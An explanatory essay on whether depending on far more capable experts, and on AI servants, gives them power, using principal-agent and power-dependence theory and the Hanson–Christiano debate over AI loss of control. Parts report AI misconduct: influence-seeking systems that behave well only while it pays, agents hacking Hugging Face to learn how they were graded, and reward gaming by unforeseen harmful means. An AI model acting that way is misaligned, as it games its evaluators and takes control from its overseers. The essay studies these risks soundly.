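# When Dependence on Experts Does Not Transfer Power to Them

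## What does it mean to depend on an expert without being ruled by one?

Modern societies depend on work that few people outside a trade can check. Patients rely on surgeons, passengers on pilots, tenants on the engineers who designed the building, and shareholders on auditors. Sociologists and political theorists have long asked whether such reliance gives experts power over the people who depend on them. The question has come up again because some people expect to rely on artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human, and to stay in charge of it much as patients stay in charge of their surgeons.

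The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) argued that being needed does not in itself give a group power. In *From Max Weber*, a posthumous English selection, Weber (1946) rejected the view of some socialists of his day that workers were powerful because the economy could not do without them, and he rejected the same reasoning about the millions of officials on whom a modern state depends. If being needed were enough, then in economies that ran on slave labour "the 'indispensable' slaves ought to have held the positions of power". Yet a few lines later he describes the power of a mature bureaucracy as "always overtowering" under normal conditions. In his account, the political master, whether a people armed with referendums, a parliament or an absolute king, faces the trained official as a dilettante faces an expert. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued scornful decrees on the abolition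 of serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

Masters needed both slaves and officials, but only officials could quietly defeat their masters' wishes. Weber does not spell out the contrast, though his account of officials suggests a reason for it. An absolute king learned about his administration only from the people who ran it, and they kept their knowledge and intentions secret where they could. A slave owner could usually see for himself whether the slaves had ploughed the field. Being needed is therefore not enough to give someone power, and the question is what else is required.

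### One patient, five terms

A woman has a failing heart valve, and only one cardiac surgeon works within a day's drive. Her *dependence* on him is how much she needs the operation and how hard it would be to get it elsewhere. The sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory of power on these two quantities. *Power* is the ability to get another party to do what it would otherwise resist, whether or not anyone uses that ability. The surgeon has power over her, even if he never thinks of using it, if he could make her accept a type of valve she dislikes because she would get no operation if she refused.

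*Formal authority* is the recognised right to decide. The patient holds it, because the surgeon may not operate without her consent. *De facto authority* is effective control over the decision, whoever holds the formal right. If she signs the form after a ten-minute explanation that she half followed, she has only approved the surgeon's decision. *Domination* is being subject to another's power when nothing reliably checks its use. The surgeon would dominate her if he could press whatever he liked on her and no court, colleague, hospital board or rival would ever hold him to account.

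Saying that a surgeon "rules" his patient could mean that he actually directs her, so that she takes what he prescribes and has no view of her own. It could also mean that he *could* direct her as he pleased, with nothing to stop him, even if he consults her about everything. People who follow a good surgeon's advice exactly rarely think of themselves as his subjects. A patient in a remote hospital with a single, saintly doctor may get her way every time and still have no protection if he decided to overrule her.

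The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit built a theory of liberty around that second patient. He called the idea "anti-power" in 1996 and "freedom as non-domination" a year later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* quotes a definition on which people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The stock example is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. The slave learns to read the master's moods and suffers even less interference. His life improves, but Pettit denies that he has become any freer, because the master could still whip him. On this view, a patient who learns to keep her surgeon in good humour may likewise be better off, but she is no freer.

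According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit and the political theorist Frank Lovett hold that only outside checks reduce domination, and that self-restraint by the powerful does not reduce it at all. Critics answer that this makes domination absurdly common. A devoted carer could always harm the person in her care, and the philosopher Marilyn Friedman has objected that the theory puts every such relationship under suspicion. The most useful reply is to consider what people can do without risk of sanction, rather than everything they could physically do. A surgeon could physically do almost anything to an unconscious patient, but he can do far less without being held to account, provided the sanctions work. Whether they work has to be settled by evidence rather than by definition.

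Lovett argues in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* that people suffer domination to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone else holds arbitrary power over them. Domination therefore requires dependency, an imbalance of power, and arbitrariness in how the stronger party may use that power. The heart patient meets the dependency condition as long as leaving would seriously harm her. She meets the imbalance condition because the surgeon can shape her choices much more than she can shape his. Whether the surgeon dominates her then depends on whether his power is arbitrary, and scholars disagree about what that means. On a procedural view, which Lovett holds, power is not arbitrary when it is reliably controlled by effective rules that everyone concerned knows about. On a democratic view, the people subject to the power must control it themselves. A surgeon whom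 the hospital watches closely but who never listens to patients would hold arbitrary power on the democratic view but not on the procedural one.

Pettit illustrates control by the person affected with an example that resembles medical consent. Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only with at least a day's notice, even if she pleads for it sooner. Bob can frustrate her wishes, but he does so on her terms and answers to her for it. The arrangement works partly because Andrea can tell whether Bob has kept to it, since she knows whether he gave her the key when she asked. The heart patient also consents on her own terms, but she has great trouble finding out whether the surgeon honoured them.

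### Knowing better and having the right to command

A surgeon knows more than the patient, but his right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls the step from knowing better to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He defines authority as the moral power to oblige others by giving commands, and separates it from brute power, a tool that people can use rightly or wrongly. To make his argument, he supposes that one religion is true. If knowledge conferred the right to rule, its adherents could rule everyone who honestly but mistakenly doubted them. Estlund thinks reasonable doubts block the adherents' claim to rule, even when those doubts are wrong.

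Estlund had made the argument the year before in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006). Even if economists do know best about policy, he wrote, some reasonable citizens could doubt it, and that is enough to stop expertise from justifying rule by economists over everyone else. He still accepted that some people may give orders. In *On Bosses* (2006), also in Cato Unbound, he insists that "What makes you boss?" is a real question and that some bosses have a satisfactory answer.

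The philosopher Jason Brennan, who favours giving the better informed more political power, accepts much of this. In a passage quoted in the Bet On It blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he agrees that a nutritionist may not force a diet on anyone, however good the diet. He argues instead that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others. His argument applies to a minister or a hospital board deciding for thousands, but hardly to a patient deciding about her own heart. Anyone who accepts it has a reason to remove formal authority from the minister or board without first showing that the expert deserves it.

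Estlund's point is about rights, so it protects the patient's formal authority well enough but not her de facto authority. The Prussian officials shelved the king's decrees even though they had no right to do so.

### Why the patient cannot simply check

Part of the difficulty is that experts sell *credence goods*, services whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after receiving them. A diner, by contrast, can judge a meal by eating it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, emphasize that the expert diagnoses what the customer needs and can then either provide it or exploit the customer's ignorance. Dulleck et al., in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish two ways economists use the term. In one, buyers do not know what they need but do notice how well off they end up. In the other, they know what they want but cannot tell whether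 they got it, as with tuna from a dolphin-friendly fishery. Surgery can have both problems. A patient who feels well a year later may never learn whether pills would have done as much, or whether the bill matched the work. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) say that the expert's advantage exists before the service and often persists after it. The seller can give too much or too little treatment, or charge for treatment that never took place.

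The rest of the difficulty comes from delegation. In economics, a *principal* delegates a task and an *agent* carries it out, usually with better information and with some aims of its own. Whatever the agent gains from this, beyond the pay needed to hire it, is an agency rent. A patient is a principal and the surgeon is her agent, while shareholders are principals and their company's managers are their agents. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) examines Weber's problem in these terms. It analyzes when an agent with no right to decide ends up deciding anyway. The paper calls this "real" authority, which means the same as de facto authority.

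In their model the principal keeps the right to decide among several options, at least one of which would be very bad for her. Translated to the clinic, let the patient's best option be worth *B* to her. With probability *E* she learns enough to choose it herself. If she does not, then with probability *e* the surgeon is informed and recommends the option he likes best, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α*, above 0 and at most 1, measures how far their aims agree. Leaving out what it costs her to inform herself, she can expect

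*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The first term covers the cases in which the patient really decides. The second covers those in which she approves the surgeon's proposal because an ignorant choice might well be worse. For example, if *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.9, the surgeon has de facto authority 81 per cent of the time, though the patient could always overrule him. If *α* is 0.95, she can still expect about 87 per cent of the best possible result. If *α* is 0.5, she can expect only about 50 per cent, even though she has the same formal right to overrule him.

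So an expert can direct nearly everything and the principal can still do very well, but this depends entirely on *α*. Aghion and Tirole show that principals may have good reason to accept the loss of control, since agents take more initiative when they expect to get their way. They also list conditions that shift de facto authority to the agent, including an overloaded principal and an urgent decision, both common in hospitals. However, the model makes the patient's position look stronger than it is. In the model, a principal who rejects every proposal gets zero and is no worse off than before, but a woman with a failing heart valve who does the same may die, so her right of refusal is worth less.

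### Five safeguards, and a servant that is not human

Aghion and Tirole treat *α* as given, but they remark that principals can raise it through recruitment, training, careers and rules. Societies attempt something similar with experts, and people usually credit five *safeguards* with the result. Professional norms are standards that practitioners learn in training and expect of one another, so that a surgeon turns down a needless operation even when nobody would find out. Liability lets an injured client sue, which makes careless work expensive for the expert. Reputation lets future clients learn about an expert's past work and take their business elsewhere. Licensing lets the state, or the profession itself under self-regulation, decide who may practise and expel those who fall short. Exit is leaving one expert or supplier for another, and the prospect of it gives the expert a reason to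 behave.

In Lovett's terms, exit reduces the patient's dependency, while the other four mainly reduce the arbitrariness of the surgeon's power. None of the five gives the patient any surgical skill. Professional norms are an awkward case because, on Pettit's strict view, a surgeon's conscience is not a check, and norms count only to the extent that other people enforce them.

The rulers Weber describes used similar devices. A king could replace a troublesome official with one of the many juniors waiting for promotion, and officials without private wealth seldom dared to risk their posts. Rulers also put experts on councils together so that they would keep one another in check. Weber was less trusting of examinations, the forerunner of the modern licence. In the translation in *Theoretical Genealogies*, he traces the demand for them to "the desire to limit the supply of candidates" for good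 positions. A licence that keeps incompetent surgeons out also leaves patients with fewer surgeons, so a safeguard against arbitrary power can make patients more dependent on the surgeons who remain.

An *AI servant* is an AI that advises people and acts on their instructions, with no formal authority over them. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between the servant and those it serves. If the gap were wide, the AI would be in both of the positions Weber described. It would have no more right to rule than the slaves had, and it would know far more about its masters' business than the masters themselves did. Some philosophers would object that software cannot dominate anyone, since Pettit and Lovett hold that only agents, beings that act on beliefs and desires, can dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination mentions the hard case of warehouse workers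 who cannot contest an algorithm's decision to cut their hours. If the algorithm is not an agent, their complaint is against the firm that runs it, but they are just as exposed to having their hours cut.

Robert Sparrow's *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) applies Pettit's theory to an AI that surpasses people in nearly everything, and concludes that its goodwill would not make them free. They would live by its permission, like the pets of a kind owner. Sparrow considers the reply that such an AI might act as an executive and not as a legislature, carrying out what people had deliberated and decided, which is very nearly the AI servant. He rejects it because power is compatible with freedom only if those subject to it can check it when they are not persuaded, and a superintelligence could stop them from doing so. He takes the premise that it could stop them from writers on superintelligence,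 among whom he calls it "an article of faith". His conclusion follows quickly if that premise is accepted, but anyone who does not accept it has to examine each check separately and ask who could operate it against a servant that understands it better than its masters do.

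## Why do some people think that depending on a far more capable servant is safe?

Writers more hopeful than Sparrow start from the record of human expertise, in which specialists have long outclassed their clients without taking charge of them. Put as strongly as its supporters could wish, their argument goes like this:

1. People depend every day on surgeons, pilots, engineers and auditors who know far more than they do about the work in hand, and these experts do not rule them.
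2. Superior ability gives an expert neither the right to command nor the means to enforce commands. Norms, liability, reputation, licensing and exit keep the expert's conduct in line.
3. These safeguards work regardless of the capability gap. They act on what the expert stands to gain or lose, and a client can withhold payment, sue or leave without understanding the expert's craft.
4. People can apply the same safeguards, or close equivalents, to an AI servant.

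Therefore, people could depend on an AI servant far more capable than any human and still not be ruled by it.

This argument combines points from the economist Robin Hanson, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. No single writer makes it in this form, and some of these four would add conditions.

### The child monarch and the able ministers

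Hanson has done the most to defend the idea that a wider gap in capability does no harm in itself. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) responds to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described people gradually losing control of their societies to capable machines. Hanson took him to be predicting that AIs would collect larger and larger agency rents as they became more capable, until the people who employed them were far worse off than if they had never done so.

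Hanson knew of nothing in the economics of agency to support such a prediction. Economists have found that agency gets harder when agents can hide information and actions, results are noisy, the parties are impatient or averse to risk, an agent is hard to replace, or agents can easily coordinate. They have not found that it gets harder when agents are smarter. Most of their models already assume perfectly rational agents, which Hanson equates with infinitely smart ones, and still yield "limited and modest agency rents and failures". He guesses that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to activity, so that if AIs let people do twice as much, people would lose about twice as much to imperfect agents and still be better off.

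Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He doubts that the child does worse on average by choosing more capable agents, or by having a more capable pool to choose from, and suspects the child does better. He leaves it to those who think AI is a special case to show why, and mentions that Google Scholar lists 234,000 papers under "principal-agent". He also expects people to learn the job by doing it. In a later passage, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he likens controlling AI ventures to controlling organisations, and thinks the effort is most productive with "actual experience with concrete fielded systems".

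Two items on Hanson's own list of what makes agency problems harder could describe AI rather well. A model far ahead of its rivals is hard to replace, and thousands of copies of one model may coordinate easily. Capability could therefore make agency problems harder indirectly, even if intelligence itself has no effect.

### Physicists do not run the world

Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, starts from a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. He points out that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means scientific and technical ability, it has little to do with who holds power, since "the physicists are not running the world". Patel thinks power comes from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Richard Trevithick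 invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire.

These examples show that ability is not enough for power, as premise 2 requires. They are less reassuring about an AI servant, because people can give it authority and trust. An AI that millions of people consulted and usually obeyed would be acquiring what Patel thinks power consists of. Patel does not promise that people will stay in charge. He accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, and he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means. One reader objected that a single AI could exist as thousands of nearly identical copies, which could pursue a shared goal without the politics that human groups need in order to act together.

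Narayanan and Kapoor also break intelligence down into "capability and power" and complain that talk of superintelligence blurs the two (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations even when AI is far more advanced, and expect more and more human work to consist of controlling it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They think people can control AI without first solving alignment (getting an AI to aim at what people want), and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

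Their medical example comes close to premise 4. They argue that doctors will not hand their decisions to a chatbot because malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation all discourage it. These safeguards mostly apply to the doctor who uses the AI. They protect patients as long as a human professional stands between the patient and the AI and can tell good advice from bad. An AI servant that advised patients directly would remove that professional.

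Narayanan and Kapoor also attach conditions to their view. They think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent, so they are not strictly defending reliance on a servant that surpasses everyone at everything. The guide concedes that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Narayanan repeated the condition in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he said the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity such as self-improvement. Two months later, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) described how hundreds of OpenAI agents had reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. OpenAI still had the right to decide what its agents did, but for a while this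 gave it little control over them. The episode is evidence against the idea that control is easy, though it does not show that a better-run company would also have failed.

### A worked model of agency rent

The standard model of hidden effort makes Hanson's point about intelligence precise. A principal hires an agent for a job that either succeeds or fails. She sees the result but not whether he worked. Working costs him 10 units of money. The job succeeds with probability 0.8 if he works and 0.4 if he does not. She can promise him a bonus *b* for success, but she cannot fine him for failure, so his pay never falls below zero. He has no better offer elsewhere.

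If he works, he expects 0.8*b* − 10. If he shirks, he expects 0.4*b*. He therefore works only if

0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*,

which means that *b* must be at least 25. With a bonus of 25 his expected pay is 0.8 × 25 = 20. Half of that covers his effort, and the other 10 is his agency rent. The principal cannot get it back by offering less, because with any smaller bonus he would do better to shirk. Nor can a rival undercut him. If an equally able agent offered to do the job for a bonus of 20, he would expect 6 from working and 8 from shirking, so the principal would have no reason to believe him.

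Now suppose that the job succeeds with probability 0.7 even when the agent shirks. The condition becomes 0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.7*b*, so the smallest bonus that works is 100. The agent's expected pay rises to 80 and his rent to 70. His rent rises because success is now much weaker evidence that he did any work, even though the work is no harder and he is no smarter than before.

In general, let effort cost *c*, and let the job succeed with probability *p* if the agent works and *q* if he does not. Then

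bonus = *c* / (*p* − *q*)  and  rent = *cq* / (*p* − *q*).

With *c* at 10 and *p* at 0.8, the results are as follows.

| Chance of success without effort (*q*) | Smallest bonus | Expected pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| 0.79 | 1,000 | 800 | 790 |

The rent depends on how well one can judge the agent's conduct from the results, and neither formula includes the agent's intelligence. Greater ability can even lower the rent. An agent who could do the same work at a cost of 5 would need half the bonus and collect half the rent. Hanson expects roughly this of the young monarch's more capable ministers.

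The agent's rent also depends on the rule against fines. Suppose the principal could charge the agent 10 to take the job and still pay him 25 for success. The agent would have the same reason to work, but on average he would earn just enough to cover his effort. *Providing Certainty* (2026) gives the general result that, in standard models, an agent with no limit on his losses earns no rent, because the principal can cut his pay equally after every outcome without changing his incentives. It also presents a different model in which the agent earns a rent even with no limit on his losses.

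The principal can also decide that effort is not worth paying for. If success is worth 500 to her and *q* is 0.7, effort adds 50 to what she can expect and costs the agent only 10. But she would have to pay 80 in expected bonuses to get it, so she does without it. She loses the benefit of the effort but never more than that, because she can always offer no bonus and accept the results. A catastrophe is hard to produce in this model because the principal knows all the odds and can always decline.

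Bonuses may not influence an AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that incentive pay "has no purchase" on an artificial agent, because the agent has no interests of its own. On this account, an AI behaves badly because its instructions leave out part of what the principal wants. An agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. If that is right, people cannot secure good conduct from an AI by paying a known amount, as the principal in the model can. But the difference between *p* and *q* would still matter, because developers who train an AI by rewarding good results face the same difficulty when bad conduct produces results that look nearly as good.

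### What the models leave out

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, looked for models with a wide capability gap between principal and agent. After a long search and conversations with contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Economists have usually studied other questions, such as how a shrewd firm exploits its customers' mistakes, and in those models the firm is the principal.

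Hanson answered, in the comments on his own post, that models of limited principals and perfectly rational agents exist and "don't display huge added agency rents". He argued that anyone who thinks relative intelligence matters should build a model that shows it. When a commenter asked which models he meant, Hanson offered a Google Scholar search and links to three papers. The commenter reported that in all three the agent was at least as limited as the principal. Economists have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, but they have hardly studied agents smarter than their principals, so the literature supports Hanson less than its size suggests.

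Carlier and Davidson's main objection is that nearly all these models assume the principal knows every action the agent can take. They described to the economist Daniel Garrett a hypothetical principal who rewards an AI for cutting carbon dioxide and thinks that capturing carbon is the only way to do it. The AI finds a chemical reaction that also works but would indirectly kill everyone, and the reward gives it an incentive to use that reaction. Garrett replied that such a model is easy to write down, and that its conclusion follows so directly that economists may see little point in studying it. He warned against taking the literature to show that such outcomes are impossible.

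The worked example can show a milder version. Suppose the principal believes that shirking succeeds 40 per cent of the time, but the agent has found a shortcut she has never thought of that succeeds 70 per cent of the time. She offers the usual 25. Honest work would earn him 10 after subtracting his effort, and the shortcut earns him 17.5, so he takes it. She gets seven successes in ten instead of the eight she expected, and may well put it down to bad luck. The formula still leaves out the agent's intelligence, but that intelligence may have determined the true value of *q*, and it certainly helps to explain why her estimate is wrong.

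Hanson was not persuaded. He wrote that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, so economists would have had every reason to model unawareness if leaving it out had missed a large share of real agency problems. He thought it was up to the critics to produce models that include unawareness and show that they were useful. Davidson and Carlier's side conceded that the most extreme AI scenarios need far more unawareness than ordinary life contains, and that this counts somewhat against those scenarios, but added that a sudden and massive gap in intelligence would naturally produce it.

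Economists have since written models of roughly this kind. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), a principal hires a more experienced agent without knowing all the types of agent she might face. If the only types she overlooks can do the work more cheaply than she imagines, no agent has a reason to tell her about them. For example, a builder who could finish the job at half the lowest price she thinks possible keeps quiet about it. Hidden costs are very different from hidden catastrophes, but in this model the agent stays silent because of what the principal fails to imagine.

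### Child monarchs who lost their thrones

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, responded to Hanson's example with real child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019). Edward V of England was deposed by his protector, who probably had him killed and reigned as Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong argues that economists find modest losses because they study settings where strong institutions punish the worst conduct. Hanson's reassurance therefore depends on whether institutions or rivals could punish a powerful AI.

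The worked model relies on the same assumption. The principal controls the money and can withhold the bonus when the job fails. An agent who could take the bonus of 25 whether or not the job succeeded would have no reason to work, and changing the bonus would not help.

Armstrong's list is weak evidence about capability because he picked rulers who fell. One reader pointed out that the useful comparison is between child monarchs and adult ones. If advisers deposed both at the same rate, that would be some evidence that the gap in wisdom made no difference. Hanson similarly argued that a handful of betrayals hardly shows that smarter agents betray more. He added that law, sociology and political science also use agency theory, and that plenty of this work doesn't rely on enforceable contracts. But he accepted that the models usually leave out norms and laws. This matters because a model can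 omit courts and still fit the facts only in countries that have them.

Carlier and Davidson give enforcement less weight than Armstrong does. They think people could enforce contracts with AIs of roughly human ability, or use powerful AIs to enforce them. They also expect people to stop using AIs once enforcement fails. A reader doubted that people would stop, since they might notice small losses and accept them in return for much larger benefits.

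### Christiano's own account

Christiano says Hanson misread him. *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways of losing control. In one, people set machines to pursue whatever is easy to measure, so police forces reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and advisers persuade investors that their money is doing good. In the other, training produces some systems that seek influence and behave well as long as doing so gains them more influence. Leaders may eventually find that "despite their nominal authority they don't actually have control", as when soldiers ignore an order. In this report's terms, they keep formal authority but lose de facto authority.

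Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that none of this requires enormous agency rents, because ordinary rents would make AIs collectively richer and people would no longer be the only powerful party. People might be wealthier than ever, much as a rising China makes Americans better off in absolute terms, and still lose badly if a conflict came. Agency models can estimate how much an agent gains from a job, but not what the agent does with those gains. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent who spends her earnings on a gun and later shoots her principal, whose death does not count as an agency rent.

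In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said this reply baffled him because he had taken agency failure to be the whole point of the original post. If the worry was about wealth, he said, any large social change can redistribute wealth, and he did not see why AI would do so more, or more suddenly, than other changes. Carlier and Davidson agreed that Christiano's wording made Hanson's reading reasonable.

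Christiano also answered the child monarch example directly, arguing that the child is worse off once the king next door hires much smarter advisers, because the child can then keep up only by delegating more and more to advisers whose work the child cannot follow. Hanson asked for a model in which more capable agents leave both rivals worse off. Christiano thought that most economists would treat an agent's greater intelligence as more information, which is known to cause agency problems. Hanson replied that only certain information causes these problems, mainly information about the agent's own ability and effort, and that he saw no obvious reason for smarter agents to have much more of it.

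If Hanson is right about that, a wider gap leaves *p* − *q* roughly where it was, and the penalties that restrain a human minister would also restrain a far more capable servant. If he is wrong, the gap hides the conduct the penalties are meant to punish and may also help the servant escape punishment. The dispute is therefore over premise 3, that the safeguards work regardless of the capability gap.

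## When does needing someone give that person power over you?

Hanson accepts that agents cause more trouble when they are hard to replace. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) made replaceability half of a general theory of power. He called power "a property of the social relation", because someone who gives orders to one neighbour often takes them from another. He complained that researchers instead treated it as a personal possession and ranked the residents of a town by how much each had. He left personal traits, skills and wealth out of the theory because their importance may vary greatly from one relationship to the next. Like the formulas for agency rent, his theory therefore has no term for intelligence. An expert's ability affects his power only if it changes what other people want from him or where else they could get it.

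### How dependence becomes power

In Emerson's theory, dependence rises with how much a person wants something and falls as it becomes easier to get elsewhere. An alternative that is hard to use lowers dependence less. If the heart patient hears of a second surgeon two days' drive away, she depends on the first one a little less, but the drop would be much larger if the second worked across the street. Emerson did not say how the two factors combine, because he thought only research could show that.

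He measured A's power over B by the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. His central claim connects power to dependence:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

power of B over A = dependence of A on B.

A person who controls something you want can refuse it, and the more a refusal would hurt you, the more you will put up with to avoid one. What you put up with may be unrelated to the thing you want. Emerson mentions someone who depends on another person for love and respect and follows that person into crime. A village's only doctor might likewise get his way in a quarrel with a patient over a fence.

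Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, separates two meanings of "dependence", both centuries old. One is being affected by something, as a harvest depends on the weather. The other is relying on something that would hurt to do without, as a navy that buys its hemp abroad depends on foreign growers. Emerson's theory concerns only dependence in the second sense.

The *power advantage* is the difference between how much each person depends on the other. Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 10, the patient's dependence on the surgeon is 9 and his dependence on her is 1. His advantage is 8. Having many patients helps him because he wants each one less, an effect that Sheldon (2015) calls satiation in *Network Exchange Theory*. If he were a beginner with a mortgage and no other patients, both figures might be 9. The relationship would then be balanced, with no advantage on either side, but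 each could still make the other give up a great deal. Two acquaintances who hardly needed each other could not. Emerson makes the same contrast between casual friends and Leopold and Loeb, two Chicago students who murdered a boy together in 1924.

Firms can be in the same position. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) describes how General Motors could not readily buy car bodies in volume from anyone but Fisher Body, while Fisher had no other customer of that size. Strong mutual dependence can also make people less inclined to leave. Three experiments in Lawler and Yoon's *Commitment in exchange relations* supported the idea that partners grow attached when their power is more equal and when their total power over each other is greater. Such partners gave each other small gifts and tended to stay together despite attractive alternatives.

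### Four ways to restore the balance

Emerson thought lopsided relationships were unstable, because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage and the weaker party then looks for relief. Each party depends on the other, and each dependence has two factors, so there are four ways to restore the balance.

The weaker party can reduce the other's power by wanting less of what they provide. A town that depends on one engineer for a new bridge can decide to keep its ferry instead, and the engineer then loses that power over the town. This works better for luxuries than for necessities, since a heart patient can hardly stop wanting to stay alive.

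A town that depends on an engineer can protect itself by finding other suppliers, a safeguard called exit. Emerson illustrates this with two children who have only each other to play with and take turns. A third child moves in and befriends one of them, who gradually starts to get his way, though none of the three need understand why. The neglected child can remedy this by making a new friend, just as the town can by finding a second engineer.

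The weaker party can also give the stronger one more to lose. Emerson described doing this by granting status, in forms ranging from praise to higher pay, and remarked that prestige is easy to give and that many recipients prize it. A village that asks its only doctor to open the fair and chair the school board gives him a reason to stay and behave well. The honours may also make the villagers less willing to contradict him.

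Finally, people who depend on the same expert can combine, leaving him no other clients. If every town in a county hires engineers through one joint office, an engineer who quarrels with one town loses them all. Emerson separates this from finding alternatives, as when two towns lend each other their junior engineers so that each needs the senior engineer less. Negotiating with him as a single client instead makes him need the towns more. Engineers can also combine, which leaves the towns with no one else to hire.

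Emerson also used coalitions to explain authority. A dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean told the lecturer to polish the dean's car, the same colleagues would side with the lecturer. Liability, licensing and enforced professional norms can be explained the same way. A patient who sues her surgeon has a court on her side, and a surgeon who wants to keep working needs a licence that other people control. But a coalition has power only over someone who wants something its members can withhold, and we can't assume that an AI servant does.

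Emerson distinguished all of these changes from *cost reduction*, in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. His example is a girl with a puritanical upbringing who badly wants to date. The young man who sometimes takes her out also sees other girls, and he makes sexual advances. She could end his power over her by ceasing to care about dates. If she revises her morals instead, giving in to this demand no longer hurts, but she is still exposed to the next one. A patient who dislikes the valve her surgeon prefers may similarly decide that she never minded it. The surgeon has as much power as before, though they now seem to agree. Clients' contentment is therefore poor evidence that an expert has no power over them.

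### A council and an engineer divide 100

Economists can put prices on dependence with a bargaining model that the mathematician John Nash devised. Emerson did not do this himself, and this version of his theory came after his article.

Suppose that a town council and an engineer can together create something worth 100. The engineer could earn 60 elsewhere, and the council would have nothing without him. Neither will accept less than it could get alone, so they are really bargaining over the remaining 40. If they split that evenly, the engineer gets 60 + 20 = 80 and the council gets 20. More generally, if the engineer's alternative is worth *e* and the council's is worth *c*,

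engineer's share = 50 + (*e* − *c*)/2.

The division depends only on the difference between the two alternatives. The council can therefore increase its share by finding a substitute worth 40 to it, or by joining with neighbouring towns so that the engineer's alternative falls from 60 to 20. Either change gives the engineer 60 and the council 40.

| Situation | Joint value | Engineer's alternative | Council's alternative | Engineer gets | Council gets | Each side's loss if they part |
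|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Council finds a substitute | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Towns combine | 100 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| More capable engineer | 200 | 120 | 0 | 160 | 40 | 40 |

The council receives 40 with either remedy, but with a substitute it loses nothing if the engineer walks out. After the towns combine, each side would lose 40 if the bargain broke down, twice as much as at the start. The bargain is more equal, and each side has more power over the other.

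In the last row, the council hires an engineer who is twice as productive and whose alternative is worth twice as much. The council gets 40 instead of 20, so it is better off, as Hanson expects of his child monarch with abler ministers, but it also has twice as much to lose. The economist Albert Hirschman, whom Baldwin quotes, likewise observed that the influence one country gains over another through trade depends on how much the other gains from that trade. A very capable expert can thus gain power by being useful, without cheating anyone or collecting a larger share.

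An alternative has to be real to affect the bargain. In *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks*, Rong and Tang (2026) calculate each party's fallback by removing the link between them and finding a stable set of deals in the remaining market. A second engineer whom six other towns also want to hire may be worth far less than 40 to the council once it has paid his fee. Competition among clients can even eliminate their gains. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, one seller faces two buyers who each value the item at 1. Both buyers want it at any lower price, so the price rises to 1 and the seller gets all the gains from the trade.

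### Experiments with strangers

Emerson reported two experiments in his article. People conformed more to a group when they wanted more from it, and less when other groups accepted them. Weak members formed coalitions to control strong ones, and within a coalition, the member who depended on it least received the greatest rewards.

Later researchers mostly used a design that Karen Cook, Emerson and two colleagues developed in 1983. Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel (2016) describe it in *Social Exchange Networks*. The experimenters assign volunteers at random to positions in a network, and each volunteer can bargain only with the people directly connected to them. Each pair trades offers over how to divide a fixed amount, and they get nothing if they don't agree in time. Nobody can make more than one deal per round. Because the positions are assigned at random, a lasting difference in earnings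 between them is unlikely to come from anyone's skill or charm.

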